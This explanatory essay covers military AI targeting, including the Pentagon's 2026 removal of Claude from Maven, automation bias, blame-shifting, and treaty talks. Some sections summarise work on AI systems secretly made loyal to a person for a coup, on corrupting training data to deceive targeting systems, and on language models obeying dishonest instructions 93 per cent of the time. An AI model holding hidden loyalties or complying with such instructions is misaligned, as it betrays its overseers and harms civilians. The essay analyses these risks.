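In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove an AI model, Claude, from its targeting software during a war. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks. On 27 February, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the department six months to phase it out, and the attack on Iran began the next day.

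Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, carried by CNA, that developers had used Claude's coding tool to build many prompts and automated workflows in Maven, so Palantir had to find another model and rebuild parts of the platform. A contractor quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets. Others delayed switching because they were still using Claude to build workflows, or expected the dispute to end.

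The department missed its August deadline. In October an official told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

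Officials describe an easier transition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". This is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who said that Claude remained in use throughout the dispute, including through Maven, though the latest use may have been in other systems. Sankar said that the replacement had no operational impact, and Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Neither cited a test of whether the new models make fewer mistakes, and strikes could continue at the same pace even if the new models made different errors.

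About seven months was less time than the contractor predicted, so the Pentagon was less dependent on Claude than some had feared. But nobody had found a fault in Claude's analysis, and if someone had, seven months would have been a long time to keep using it.

### What it costs to switch off a faulty system

An armed force that discovers a serious fault in its software can keep using it until a replacement is ready, or do without. If it chooses the lesser evil each month, then

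*total cost* = *months until a replacement works* × *the smaller monthly cost*

Suppose the faulty software does 6 units of harm a month. An army whose analysts can still work by hand would lose 2 units a month without it, so it switches the software off and loses 14 over seven months. An army without such analysts would lose 20 a month, so it leaves the software running and accepts 42 over the same period. The second army has a reason to do this even if it fully understands the fault. It may also keep the software on for too long, because the army bears the losses from switching it off while civilians bear much of the harm from its errors.

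A second supplier shortens the wait. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. These are alternatives to Claude, but not to Maven. The decision to make Maven a program of record "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's technology, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In 2025, the Pentagon had already raised the Maven contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

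A choice of models would not have helped at Minab, where the error was in the database. A new model can also fail in unfamiliar ways, so analysts who have learned where the old one goes wrong must learn the new one's faults.

### Ordinary tools and harmful dependence

Armed forces have given up many manual skills without regret. Kahn describes the progression from bombsights that helped bombardiers calculate when to release a bomb to the guidance kits of the late 1990s, for which an operator only had to enter coordinates. Kahn argues that handing technical details to machines can leave people more time for strategic choices and for complying with the laws of war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar case for air planning, where staff now have to contact squadrons to find out which pilots have qualified on which weapon. Software could look this up without weakening anyone's judgement.

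A drop in speed without the tool is therefore a poor sign of harmful dependence. The staff who returned to Excel were slower and annoyed, but they could still do the searches. It matters more whether people can recognise a bad result by some other means, and whether they can then stop using the tool without serious consequences. The F/A-18 pilot can recognise a bad launch even with both hands off the stick, because the Navy's manual tells pilots to monitor the launch closely.

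A targeting cell could be in the opposite position. Suppose two cells lose their software for a week. One reviews a tenth as many targets as usual but catches the same share of the errors among them. The other keeps up its pace by approving old database entries, but its staff no longer know how to tell which are wrong. A commander who counted only targets would think the second cell depended less on the software.

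## How dependence opens the way to deliberate misuse

Nearly everyone in the cases so far was trying to hit the right target. The Patriot crew that fired at a Tornado and the staff who put a school on Centcom's list made mistakes that they would presumably have wanted pointed out, unlike someone who intends harm. If an organisation has stopped checking its software, a leader can use the software to get killings approved that a careful reviewer would question, and an enemy can gain by making the software go wrong.

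Some forms of misuse depend on over-trust, but others would work even if nobody trusted the machine. The evidence ranges from testimony about a recent war to forecasts of coups that have not happened.

### Who takes the blame

A government that wants to kill people whom the law protects can have software produce their names and an officer approve them. When the killings become public, the government can say that the software made an error or that the officer should have caught it. Either explanation draws attention away from whoever configured the software and told the officer to hurry.

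Philosophers have asked whether anyone would be to blame in such cases. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But when a machine learns while in use, its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither of them controlled. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, although nobody gave it a bad command or programmed it incorrectly. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did.

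In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned about the risk, and a machine that learns can do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer accepted some risk, as artillery officers do with stray shells, but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He concluded that using the weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He saw a version of the same problem when a person makes the final decision, as when a fighter pilot fires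 at an icon that software has labelled hostile.

This argument requires a machine more independent than today's weapons, which Sparrow himself likened to other long-range weapons that can go astray. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, calls the argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One form of the objection is that if the machine really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it could not be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the people who built and used it made the decisions. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That might work for a conscientious minister, but a leader who wanted to avoid blame would have every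 reason to refuse.

For such a leader, whether the public believes in the gap matters more than whether it is real. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the drone became more autonomous. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blaming a machine made people blame the human involved less, and vice versa. These results suggest that a machine can take some of the blame off the people who work with it. They don't cover the politicians who bought it, whom voters might still blame.

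Blame can also fall too heavily on the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and part of the reactor core melted. No instrument directly showed them the water level in the steam generator tank, and another tank gave a misleading picture. Managers had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks. Yet the press focused on human error. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer for not aborting a missile arguably did something similar. *Who is controlling whom?*, an article on AI in security, warns that people who keep the final decision risk becoming "moral scapegoats".

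The surveys conflict with Elish's cases, perhaps because survey participants judged a case described to them, while the public learned about Three Mile Island largely from the plant's managers and officials. A government that controls the account of a strike can choose which explanation to offer.

### Feeling less responsible beforehand

A machine can also make people more willing to do harm by letting them distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Cummings (2006) called this distance a moral buffer in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Her example is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to consult it, but an overworked doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

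Cummings based part of her argument on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. In her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when they could not. Artillery already put victims out of sight, but software also lets people attribute the decision to a machine. An opinion piece reposted by Formosa Deportiva quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving comrade and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

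Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible responses, and software left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. People with one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants could also reject every response, and did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

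Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. A targeting screen might let an officer choose between two munitions for the same house but include no option to spare it. Having made a choice, the officer might well feel responsible for the strike. This could make the officer more careful, or just a more convincing scapegoat. The experiment measured what people felt about a crashed delivery drone, so it does not show that a moral buffer makes anyone more willing to kill.

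The best reply to the worry that machines give leaders cover is that leaders escaped blame long before AI, and that machines at least keep records. The Intercept (2021) recounts that after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the military at first insisted it had targeted a terrorist. The Aegis recordings from the *Vincennes*, by contrast, let investigators correct the crew's account. But records are useful only if someone keeps them and lets investigators see them. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when asked about civilian deaths from American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

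### A policy hidden in a setting

A government can also have more people killed by changing the number that sets how readily its targeting software identifies someone as a target. Matthias describes a similar choice in software that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms, because a false alarm does not immediately threaten the patient's life. This engineering decision was also a judgement about which error is worse. Targeting software requires the same kind of judgement, but its false alarms can kill people.

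A little algebra shows what a threshold implies. Suppose a score accurately gives the probability that a person is a fighter, and the army attacks everyone who scores at least *t*. For a person exactly at the threshold, the expected benefit of killing a fighter equals the expected harm of killing a civilian. If *B* is the benefit and *C* the harm, then

*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *C*, so *C* ÷ *B* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

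An army that strikes whenever a target is at least 90 per cent likely to be a fighter is treating a civilian's death as nine times as bad as a fighter's death is useful. At a threshold of 50 per cent it gives the two equal weight, and at 20 per cent it gives the civilian's death only a quarter as much weight. Few ministers would announce that last ratio, but a technician could set it by entering a threshold of 0.2. The calculation also leaves out the harm to anyone else in the house.

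The number of civilian deaths an army permits depends on both its threshold for marking someone as a target and the number of civilian deaths it will accept for each target. An army that marks 10,000 people and accepts up to five civilian deaths for each has permitted up to 50,000 deaths. If it doubles the list by lowering the threshold and raises the limit to 15, it has permitted up to 300,000. Officers who used Lavender described both kinds of change, although the Israeli military disputes much of their account. Hehir adds that 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and still kill thousands of civilians in total, which someone approving a single strike would not see.

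Careful review makes a lowered threshold harder to hide. In the earlier illustration, about 10 per cent of the list was wrong at the high threshold and 57 per cent at the low one. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors would reject about eight names in every hundred at the high threshold and 46 at the low one, and would surely ask why rejections had risen. Reviewers who approve everything would reject none in either case. Rubber-stamping therefore lets errors through and also removes a sign that the threshold has changed, so the people who approve the strikes may not know about the new policy.

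Some evidence suggests that people behave worse when they can set a goal and leave the details to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues published in 2025. In one task, participants earned more money for reporting a higher roll of a die. When they reported it themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12 to 16 per cent were. The dial let them obtain a false report without asking for one. A commander who asks for "more targets" is in a somewhat similar position, though cheating for a small bonus is very different from killing.

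Software can log a threshold with a date and a name, which is one advantage over the old methods. Commanders have always been able to loosen standards with a hint or by praising units that report more kills, and a hint leaves no written record for a court. An army that published its limits, or showed them to an independent inspector, would be easier to hold to account than one that relied on its officers' discretion. In Gaza, however, the reported figures came from anonymous officers.

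### Orders that nobody can refuse

Rulers who want to turn weapons on their own people have needed soldiers willing to fire them. The opinion piece that Formosa Deportiva reposted gives the example of Egypt in 2011, when the army made clear that it would not fire on the crowds demanding the removal of President Hosni Mubarak, and he fell. With autonomous weapons, he might have stayed in power. The piece also criticizes the latest UN report on these weapons for covering war but not domestic repression.

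An order is more likely to be refused when more people must carry it out. Suppose an order to shoot protesters needs the cooperation of ten unit commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. If the order needs just two operators, both will obey 64 per cent of the time. Real officers watch each other, so one refusal may encourage others, which gives a ruler even more reason to fear refusal. Cummings recommends designing systems to involve as few people as possible in each decision, because responsibility tends to dissolve in a group, but this also leaves fewer people who can refuse.

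*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends this argument from repression to seizing power. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems could secretly make them loyal to another person or group. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons and cyberattacks. A coup can succeed with a small force if the other troops stay in barracks, so machines would not need to replace an entire army.

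But soldiers do not reliably refuse. In August 2013, two and a half years after the army had spared the crowds, Egyptian security forces cleared a protest camp at Rabaa al-Adawiya Square in Cairo. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead. The generals had also gained from Mubarak's fall, so conscience was not the only reason for their restraint in 2011. Autonomous weapons would remove the safeguard of soldiers' refusal, which sometimes works, though nobody can predict how often it would have worked.

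Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think designers could build a safeguard into AI systems by requiring them to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such a system might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript, but the early evidence is discouraging. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, people who received fully dishonest instructions in the die task obeyed 42 per cent of the time, while a language model obeyed 93 per cent. In a tax game the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The safeguard that worked best was for the user's own instructions to ban cheating explicitly, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to include such a ban.

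This problem also affects weapons. Whoever owns a weapon's software can usually change it, and may not want it to refuse orders. *Hands on the Trigger*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that in the 2026 dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon wanted full capabilities and rejected the limits the company wanted to keep. Armed forces have respectable reasons for this position, since people could die if a weapon wrongly refused a lawful order. But a software rule against firing on protesters does not protect them if the ruler can delete it.

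Even without autonomous weapons, over-trust in machine judgement could make people less likely to refuse a ruler's abusive orders. An officer ordered to arrest the organisers of a peaceful march knows what the order means. If software instead sends the officer a list of "suspected militants", with the organisers' names among forty others, there is no obvious order to refuse, and the officer would have to check the names to find a reason to. The ruler still depends on people to make the arrests, but they no longer know that they are suppressing a protest.

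### Wars that cost voters little

Sparrow noted that one attraction of uncrewed weapons is that they avoid "the politically unacceptable cost of friendly casualties". In democracies, the prospect of such casualties helps restrain leaders. A government that sends machines has to justify fewer deaths among its own soldiers, so it may start wars it would otherwise have avoided, or fight for longer.

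In June 2011, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that American operations in Libya did not amount to the "hostilities" that would require Congress's approval after 60 days. One of his reasons was that American forces, which were using crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones, had suffered no casualties and were in little danger of any. More autonomy in weapons would allow a government to fight on a larger scale with as little risk to its own side.

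Protecting soldiers is good in itself, and losing a machine instead of a person can sometimes prevent a war. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have chosen differently if Iran had killed a pilot. Voters may also object to the weapons themselves. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that surveys often find opposition to them, although experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context.

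A president can count on having no American casualties without believing that the targeting is accurate, so trust in the machine's judgement is not essential here. But it would probably make the decision easier, because a leader who believes that AI makes strikes precise may also expect few civilian deaths and see even less reason to hesitate.

### An enemy who chooses the error

An outsider who learns what makes a trusted system fail can cause that failure deliberately and so launch an attack with the owner's missiles. In the Chinese ship incident, for example, an enemy who had planted the chatbot's false claim could have brought the United States and China into a confrontation using almost no resources.

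Deception is an old tactic in war and works well on people. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden Ukrainian replicas of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enemies to corrupt the data that systems learn from, feed the systems misleading inputs and manipulate their behaviour. Engineers could usually work out why older software had failed because they could read the rules it followed, but current models learn from examples, so their failures are harder to trace.

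Identical software also fails in identical ways. Suppose a decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a human crew, and 20 crews each judge it independently. On average it fools two of them, and the chance that it fools all 20 is almost zero. If 20 drones run the same software and the decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling that software, it still fools two drones on average, but one time in ten it fools all 20, a difference that an army would miss if it compared only the averages.

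Someone who questions the machine's output could catch many such deceptions by checking a second source, just as an analyst in Talbert's exercise recognised a disguised man by his walk. No such person is monitoring an autonomous weapon that is out of radio contact. Jamming by the enemy is one of the main reasons for using these weapons, so the enemy can help create the conditions in which nobody can notice the deception.

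But machines may not be easier to deceive than people. A single informant misled the United States about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Software that compares radar, heat and video may identify a wooden launcher as a decoy even if it looks convincing on a screen. Enemies also have to find out what the software responds to, which armies try to keep secret. There seems to be no public record of a strike caused by deliberately corrupted training data.

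### Would people behave any better?

Human soldiers also commit atrocities. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a leading supporter of the view that machines could "be capable of performing more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers" (quoted in Ferguson, 2025). A machine has no comrades to avenge and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians. People can also kill innocents without malice. According to The Intercept, drone operators in the Kabul strike watched a man load water containers into his car and concluded that he was preparing a suicide bombing. They fired as he reached home and three children ran out to greet him.

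Distrust of machines can also cause harm. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander who chooses a familiar but less discriminating human process over a more precise AI is not innocent, because the commander accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm. This is a serious point where the AI really is more precise, but the commander needs evidence of that, and Filler describes the AI option in this comparison as "less proven".

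Arkin's argument applies best to crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, and much less to crimes that their leaders order. Suppose soldiers in some war unlawfully kill 70 people on their own initiative and carry out half of the unlawful killings their leaders order. A perfectly obedient machine would commit none of those 70 killings, but it would carry out all of the killings the leaders ordered.

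| Unlawful killings ordered | Carried out by soldiers | Carried out by machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 60 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 70 + 100 = 170 | 200 |

With these invented numbers, using machines leads to fewer unlawful killings as long as the leaders order fewer than 140 of them. Arkin's supporters tend to imagine a government that wants to obey the law, while people who worry about coups imagine one that does not, and both may be right about the government they have in mind. But governments can change faster than arsenals, so a country that buys obedient weapons under a decent government may later have a worse one in charge of them.

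### Which dangers depend on over-trust

Better reviewers would help with only some of these dangers. The table covers the case where every reviewer has well-calibrated trust, enough time and the freedom to say no.

| Danger | Would such reviewers stop it? | Does it need autonomous weapons? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders use the machine or its operator as cover | Partly, by rejecting unlawful targets | No | Experiments on blame and felt responsibility; cases from industry |
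| A setting hides a policy | Often, because they would notice more bad targets | No | Disputed testimony about Gaza |
| Nobody is left to refuse | No, if the weapons need no approval | Yes, except where a list deceives the people carrying out the order | Forecast |
| War becomes politically cheaper | No | No, since remote weapons are enough | Observed with aircraft and drones; a forecast for autonomous weapons |
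| An enemy deceives the system | Often, if they have another source and enough time | No, but autonomy makes it worse | Decoys observed against people; corrupted training data a forecast |

Over-trust matters most for hidden policies and deception, because both rely on someone accepting a result that a check would have called into question. Even these can succeed without over-trust, because officers ordered to accept a list, as Abraham's sources say they were with Lavender, may approve names they doubt. Calibrated trust would help such officers only if they also had a real right to refuse.

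## What law and military policy require of the human

Under the laws of war, an officer who doubts a name on a target list has a duty to check it and a right to refuse it. The duty is older than targeting software and applies whatever tool produced the list. It is less clear how much checking the law requires, and whether anyone would notice if an officer did none.

### What an attacker has to judge

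News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties of attackers, who must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, details these duties. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it, but customary law binds them to much the same core duties.

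Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Under the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Much of the evidence is factual, and sensors and databases can supply it.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software might estimate that a strike on a radar will kill four civilians, but data alone cannot settle whether four deaths are excessive. That depends on a moral judgement and on how much the radar matters to a plan that may change within the hour.

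Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so a planner with a week has to check more than a Patriot crew with a minute. If a drone has no radio link, nobody can call off its attack, so the operator's earlier choice of area and time matters more.

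### Relying on software to meet these duties

The protocol does not require officers to see a target themselves. Commanders have always relied on scouts, maps and radar. In a 2003 case about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the test for proportionality as what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". If the same test applies to software, an officer may rely on it when there is good evidence that it works in the conditions at hand and no sign that the entry in question is wrong.

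Blanchard and Bruun treat the permissible degree of reliance as an open question. The legal problem they see with autonomous weapons is that the user may be unable to foresee and control their effects. Their concern about decision-support software is instead that the user may rely on it too heavily when making legal assessments and become a "passive approver".

Software also changes what is feasible. If a program can compare a target's newest image with older ones in seconds, a planner who skips the comparison can hardly argue that it was impractical. But software also lets commanders plan 1,000 strikes for one day, which leaves little time to verify each. Commanders choose the pace of an air campaign, unlike a crew that has only a minute to respond to an incoming missile. If they could use that pace as an excuse, an army could reduce its duty to verify by attacking faster, which seems contrary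 to the rule's purpose of protecting civilians. The UN mission on Minab, at least, did not accept that the United States had done everything feasible.

Because Article 57 governs what attackers do, an officer who approves a target without verifying it may breach the article even if the target turns out to be an enemy tank. Such breaches are hard to detect, because few people investigate a strike that hit a tank. Suppose an officer approves 100 targets without checking them and 95 are lawful. Investigators will look at five strikes at most, and each time the officer can reply that the software is right 95 per cent of the time. They would notice the habit only if they examined all 100 approvals together, and the protocol does not provide for routine inspections of that kind.

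The protocol also requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. Reviewers can identify a badly designed weapon, but these reviews mostly happen before anyone has used it in war, and so before its users have had time to form bad habits.

### Human judgement and human control

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. According to WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), an Associated Press story, the current version, from 2023, requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them.

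This rule covers only what a design allows, so a screen with a clear picture and an "approve" button could satisfy it even if the operator pressed the button 500 times without looking. The word "appropriate" also allows people to exercise their judgement early. American officials have long held that the directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

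"Meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013, is more demanding because it concerns the attack itself. A commander who puts a Patriot battery in automatic mode because enemy missiles are on their way has exercised judgement, which might well be appropriate. But if a crew member then has a few seconds to interpret a symbol, and does not know that the system can mistake aircraft for missiles, few campaigners would call that meaningful control. An inspector who applied this standard would at least have to ask how much time and information people had. No treaty defines the phrase, though, so a government could declare 20 seconds per target meaningful.

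The American standard may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports, and it does not seem to have released one since. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, and it is not publicly known whether an update will keep its words about human judgement.

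The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement protects commanders from software that disobeys them, but it does little to keep them from deferring to its judgement.

### The software that the directive leaves out

Whatever the new version says about autonomous weapons, the directive has had a large gap. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected, but it does not cover software that suggests targets to that person. For example, as far as anyone has reported, the Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew where people sent them. The error came from the target list, so a rule about the missile would not have caught it.

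To close this gap, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement that involved such a system. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and the software would have to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

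Only the logs would do much to expose rubber-stamping. An officer can sign for a strike, and affirm that the review was careful, without having opened the file. Naming one accountable person might even make things worse if that person has no time to do the job, because it would create a scapegoat. The readable record may also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

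The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have the same gap, because their characterisation of an autonomous weapon excludes a program that only recommends targets to an officer. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments: bring decision-support software into the existing talks, start separate ones, or give it no special treatment. They think the evidence could justify any of the three. Adding the software to the existing talks would avoid having to set up a new forum, but those talks have spent more than ten years on autonomous weapons alone.

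### How automation bias entered the rules

The rules that do mention automation bias are not binding. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. Endorsing countries say they will train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training is sensible, but the Patriot crews that the Army retrained after 2003 still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. A government could also meet this commitment by giving everyone a course without ever checking how they behaved afterwards.

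The UN's Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, provides that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" before they deploy a weapon and, where applicable, throughout its life. A government could therefore study its own operators in the field, but because the clause names no measure and sets no limit, it could also point only to a slide in a training course.

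In a March 2026 statement on the draft, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. Yet the draft applies only to weapons that select their own targets. Users can trust these weapons too much when deciding where to send them, but the clause would not cover an officer approving a target list from Lavender or Maven, which is where critics most fear automation bias.

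Other parts of the December draft could do more. Under them, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and make sure people could deactivate it in time. These limits would reduce the harm from an error even if the operator had stopped paying attention. Inspectors could also check them against mission records much more easily than they could check an operator's state of mind.

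### Whether states deleted a duty to review targets

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Later that month, The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards on the last day, including a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. According to IANS, the Post drew on documents and three people familiar with the closed-door talks, which lasted nearly 15 hours that day.

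The December draft had no clause requiring a person to approve each target. Such a clause would not have suited a text about weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. The nearest equivalent was a measure on the chain of command, which included "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The same measure called for due regard for ethical considerations, which the Post also lists as removed. The "review" clause may therefore be a later version of this measure, though drafters could instead have added something stronger in 2026, as they did with other safeguards.

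| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Reported outcome, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law | Kept, but tied to the law of armed conflict |
| Legal assessment | A human assesses the legal obligations | The Post reports that states removed a duty to review targets identified by AI |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
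| Predictable and reliable weapons | No such clause | In a later draft, then deleted |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair removed it the day before adoption |
| Automation bias | States prevent and mitigate it as much as possible | Not among the reported cuts |

Other evidence supports the broader claim that states weakened the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a later preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate complaining that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the provisions for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons. It later reported that the references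 to traceability and explainability had also disappeared.

But the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, shows that the chair had already dropped the paragraph on manufacture himself. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

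The Pentagon included traceability and reliability in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020, and NATO did the same in 2021. The United States may therefore have objected to writing them into an international text that could become a treaty, rather than to the principles themselves. The loss still matters for over-trust, because traceability would help investigators work out whether an operator had any basis for trusting the weapon.

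The final report still requires control and human judgement, but that phrase is open to interpretation. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey's delegate said before the report's adoption that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that the group's chair asked delegates in 2025 whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. If they can, a commander who activates a weapon in the morning without thinking much about that afternoon's traffic might still satisfy the rule.

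### The Review Conference of November 2026

The states that belong to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report, and finished in the early hours of 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

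InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The level of support depends on the question. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. None of these majorities was enough, because the convention works by consensus among its 128 members.

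Supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It would also limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). They could attack tanks, but presumably not a house that fighters are using, because the house is military only through its use.

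A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would depend less on a careful operator than the other proposals would. If the weapon may attack only tanks and missiles, nobody has to decide in seconds whether a man at a window is a fighter. The ban would not protect people inside a vehicle that the weapon mistakes for a tank, or people whom an officer kills with an ordinary missile while acting on a software recommendation.

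Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form it takes. He also argued that these weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. The United States argued similarly in earlier rounds that existing law is sufficient and that greater autonomy can make attacks more accurate. Autonomy may make some weapons more accurate, but if each state decides for itself what counts as human control, outsiders have no standard for judging whether a person properly assessed an attack before approving it.

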